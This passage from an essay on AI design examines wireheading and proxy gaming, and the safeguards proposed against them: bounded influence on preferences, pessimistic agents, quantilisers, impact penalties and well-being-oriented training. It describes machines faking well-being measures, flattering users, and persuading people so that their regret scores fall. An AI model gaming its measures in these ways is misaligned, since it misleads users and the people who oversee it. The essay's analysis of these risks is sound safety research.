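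A designer could also require the other goods to stay at 40 or more and let the machine maximise feeling within that limit. The result would probably resemble the life of the woman whose implant keeps her delighted while she works and sees friends. Many people who reject a life of motionless bliss might accept hers.

This assumes that the machine cannot fake the other goods. If it measures friendship by asking people whether they feel close to someone, it can make them feel close while they remain alone. *Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026) describes the same risk in devices that adjust brain stimulation automatically. A controller rewarded for reducing reported distress might relieve the distress or make the person less inclined to report it. Each additional good therefore needs its own measure, which can also fail.

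When a design scores several goods, the formula that combines the scores determines how much one bad measure matters. If the scores are added, a machine that can fake a knowledge score of 1,000 may neglect everything else. If they are multiplied, or only the lowest counts, faking one score doesn't raise the total while another stays at zero, though the machine could still fake them all.

Some goods would be genuine even if the machine produced them directly. If it implanted a knowledge of French in someone, she would really speak French. But an implanted memory of climbing a mountain would not make her a climber, because an achievement depends on what she did. To protect goods such as achievements, the objective has to refer to people's histories as well as their present states, and the machine has to find out what really happened.

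### Limits on changing people

*Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) suggests that AI researchers could borrow another remedy from moral philosophy, which is to constrain the machine's actions. This may be simpler than repairing a utilitarian objective. The paper cites the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who wrote of devices "for countering such specific evils". Such constraints challenge the fourth premise, that nothing in the machine's objective counts against direct production.

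Bostrom's example of a programmer who forbids one way of producing smiles after another shows the weakness of banning particular methods. Kanwal and Tran instead limit the effect on the person, whatever method the machine uses. Their machine tries to increase a person's well-being but may use only plans that satisfy five "meta-preferences", which are higher-level preferences about how a system may change someone. The last column of the table applies each meta-preference to a woman whom wireheading keeps contented.

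| Meta-preference | What it requires | Effect on a contented wirehead |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her urges, goals, commitments and values do not stay in serious conflict | Allows it if the wire is all she wants |
| Reflective endorsement | She does not look back and wish the machine had acted differently | Allows it if she approves afterwards |
| Bounded influence | The machine changes her preferences only to a limited extent | Forbids it if the wire greatly changes what she wants |
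| Epistemic integrity | The machine does not add to the factual errors behind her preferences | Allows it, since she need not believe anything false |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the machine is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | Counts against it while the machine is unsure |

Most of the protection therefore comes from bounded influence. Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences under the machine's plan with those she would have under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. If gap(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the plan must satisfy

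gap(t) ≤ δ at every time, and Σ gap(t) ≤ B

They describe δ as a limit on how fast preferences may shift, but the formula is stricter. It caps the total distance from the baseline at each moment, so a series of small, agreeable steps can't get round it. The woman in the earlier example lost two percentage points of her concern for things other than pleasure with each improvement in her mood. If δ is 10 points, she reaches the limit after five steps, and a sixth would break it. If B, which limits the sum of the gaps over time, is 60, the gaps of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 have already used up 30. Staying where she is for three more periods uses up the rest, and she then has to return to the baseline.

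The same limits would stop a teacher from giving a child a lasting love of reading. Kanwal and Tran propose changing the baseline. For an educational system, one might compare the child's preferences with those she would have developed under a human tutor, so that only the machine's additional influence counts. But in a society where most people already choose wireheading, comparing outcomes with what would have happened anyway would protect hardly anyone. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is also inadequate for addiction, where leaving people's preferences alone may preserve the harm.

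Kanwal and Tran's framework leaves open, for future research, how to measure the gap, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. They accept these difficulties because they think the alternative, the cautious ParetoUD rule that Carroll and colleagues proposed, is worse and would often leave a system doing nothing.

Bounded influence would not prevent one kind of wireheading. Because the brain produces wanting and liking separately, a careful machine might give someone intense pleasure without changing what she wants. Whether it did so would depend on what it counts as well-being, which Kanwal and Tran define as including objective parts of a good life as well as satisfied preferences. They add that no machine can observe this target directly, so it would again have to rely on measures that can be faked.

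### Machines that search less hard

The fourth premise also assumes that the machine finds and chooses the option with the highest score. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that is cautious about untested options. It keeps many models of how the world works and gives each a probability. It then selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β, and picks the plan with the best worst case across those models.

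For example, suppose the agent assigns 70 per cent probability to a model in which stimulating everyone earns a reward of 1.0, and 26 per cent to one in which the attempt goes wrong and earns 0. Ordinary help earns 0.6 in the first model and 0.5 in the second. If β is 50 per cent, the agent considers only the first model and stimulates everyone. If β is 95 per cent, it considers both models. Stimulation then earns 0 in the worst case and ordinary help earns 0.5, so the agent chooses ordinary help.

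Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human, who sometimes chooses for it. The agent is more likely to let the mentor choose when it thinks the mentor might get much more reward than the agent itself would in its worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks the mentor to choose falls towards zero.

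Their main safety result is that, for any unprecedented event up to a chosen level of complexity, designers can set β so that the agent never becomes the first to cause it, with a probability as high as they like. They do not have to know which event to worry about. If nobody has ever put all of humanity into permanent bliss, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to do so, even if its designers never thought of wireheading.

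The guarantee would probably also stop the agent from curing Alzheimer's disease before its mentor did, because a cure would be unprecedented too. The protection against wireheading ends once there is a precedent, for example if the mentor wireheads a consenting patient. The agent's calculations are also intractable in general, so a real system could only approximate the agent and might not have its guarantee.

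Quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, rely on chance. A quantiliser starts from a collection of plans that people might plausibly come up with, each with a probability. It ranks them by score, keeps the best fraction q and picks one of those at random, according to their original probabilities. If a plan has probability p in the original collection, the quantiliser chooses it with a probability of at most

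p / q

Suppose that one of 10,000 equally likely plans for making people happy is wireheading, and that it has the highest score. A maximiser always picks it. A quantiliser that keeps the top 1 per cent chooses at random from 100 plans, so it picks wireheading with a probability of 1 in 100. The other 99 are good plans that a talented person might have thought of.

The risk accumulates, so after 100 independent choices of this kind, the chance of having picked wireheading at least once is about 63 per cent. Keeping the top 10 per cent instead would lower the risk of each choice to 1 in 1,000 but allow worse plans. The method also depends on wireheading being rare in the original collection, and it would become less rare if safe and pleasant brain implants came into ordinary use.

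Researchers have also proposed penalising a machine for its impact, meaning the difference between what happens when it acts and what would have happened if it had done nothing. But a physical measure of impact may overlook an electrode in someone's brain, because the device is small and changes little outside the skull. For the electrode to count as a large impact, the measure would have to include changes to people's minds and lives, and designers would again have to decide which of these matter. They would also have to set the penalty low enough for the machine to cure diseases, since cures change people's lives a great deal.

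### Following instructions instead of maximising welfare

The companies that build the leading AI systems mostly describe a different goal. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including human agency. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Within boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what that is.

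Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as what they want at the moment, without being paternalistic. It should not encourage people to rely on it in ways they would not endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so there is no harm in writing it for them. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while also caring whether they have support elsewhere.

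Neither document gives the model a welfare score to maximise. If a user asks such a model to make her happier, it should work out what she means, and hardly anyone who asks for this wants electrodes in their brain. If the model actually follows this guidance, the first premise is false.

But training determines how a model behaves, and it may not produce the behaviour that a company's document describes. OpenAI's guidance already told models not to flatter people when the company released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered them. A model can follow instructions in most conversations and still have learned to seek approval. Following instructions also does not prevent wireheading when a user understands the procedure and asks for it. The company then has to decide whether to set a limit, which would override the choice of someone who might be right about her own good.

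In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that giving people what they ask for is not enough, and that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. A good parent does not grant every request for sweets, and a good therapist does not accept everything a client says. Anderson and colleagues also cite research in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but did not become better off.

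The paper gives the example of a user who keeps asking whether ambiguous messages from a romantic interest are a good sign. "They're probably just busy" is comforting, and no single answer of this kind is wrong. But weeks of such answers may keep the user from looking honestly at the situation, and a system that learns from ratings of single replies will never detect this. The proposed mode would let users choose whether the AI acts as a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks with them, or a coach who challenges them. The AI would briefly explain its disagreements, and users could overrule it.

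Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists connect with well-being, such as helping the user to see another person's point of view. The second trains a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their later results and gives a higher rank to those that leave people with less regret or greater clarity. For studies of whether the mode works, they recommend established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction With Life Scale, with follow-ups days or weeks later.

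These designs do not equate well-being with pleasure. A woman in labour, for example, may be in great pain and extremely happy. But several of their signals still measure a person's state, and a wirehead would give perfect answers whether asked immediately or a month later. Waiting longer before asking guards against flattery whose effect wears off, but not against wireheading, because its effect lasts.

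A system that can only talk cannot implant electrodes, but it can lower someone's regret either by helping her make a better decision or by persuading her that a bad one was fine. She would give the same answer on a questionnaire either way. Planning further ahead may even favour persuasion, since Carroll and colleagues proved that changing what people want can become worthwhile for a system with a long enough horizon.

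Anderson and colleagues offer a partial answer to wireheading. They want separate targets for truthfulness, support and the user's agency, with explicit limits on manipulation, so that a system could not make up for deceiving people by making them content. They expect objections about paternalism, and reply that users would choose the system's mode, see its reasons and be able to leave it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want outsiders to be able to check what each mode optimises.

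Users' ability to leave also depends on what the company wants. *Yes, we can! But should we?* warns that a company may prefer an intervention that keeps people coming back over one that leaves them satisfied and able to stop. Interest in AI that promotes well-being now extends to AI companies. Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI for human flourishing.

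Anderson and colleagues would use the follow-up questionnaires first to evaluate systems and later, if the questionnaires prove valid, to train them. Evaluation is much safer. If a system has never learned to raise the score, a fall in users' life satisfaction after a month is useful evidence that something has gone wrong, and a rise is some evidence of benefit. Once the system trains on the same score, a rise may mean only that it has learned to get better answers from users. A company that wants to do both would need to keep some measures out of training, including reports from people who know the user and records of what she did with her time.
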